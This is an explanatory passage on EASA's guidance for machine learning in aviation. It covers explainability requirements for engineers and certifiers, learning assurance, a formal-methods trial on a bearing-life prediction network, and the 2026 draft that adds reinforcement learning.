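EASA distinguishes the explanations that end users need from those that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need. EXP-01 concerns the second group and does not prescribe a method. EASA expects this group to need explanations at every level of automation, with stricter demands on more critical systems. It considers learning assurance, the evidence that the training process and the resulting model meet their requirements, a prerequisite for explanation, and calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence this evidence provides. Explanations can then supplement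 learning assurance by adding to the evidence that the model has no unintended functions.

EASA also worked with Collins Aerospace to test formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last (*EASA's IPC Project ForMuLA*, 2023). They found that formal methods could help assess the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to scale. The network informs maintenance on the ground and does not control anything, so the project did not have to deal with a closed loop.

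EASA (2026) first included reinforcement learning in its guidance in the proposed Issue 03, which it opened for comments in June. The draft also covers advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.
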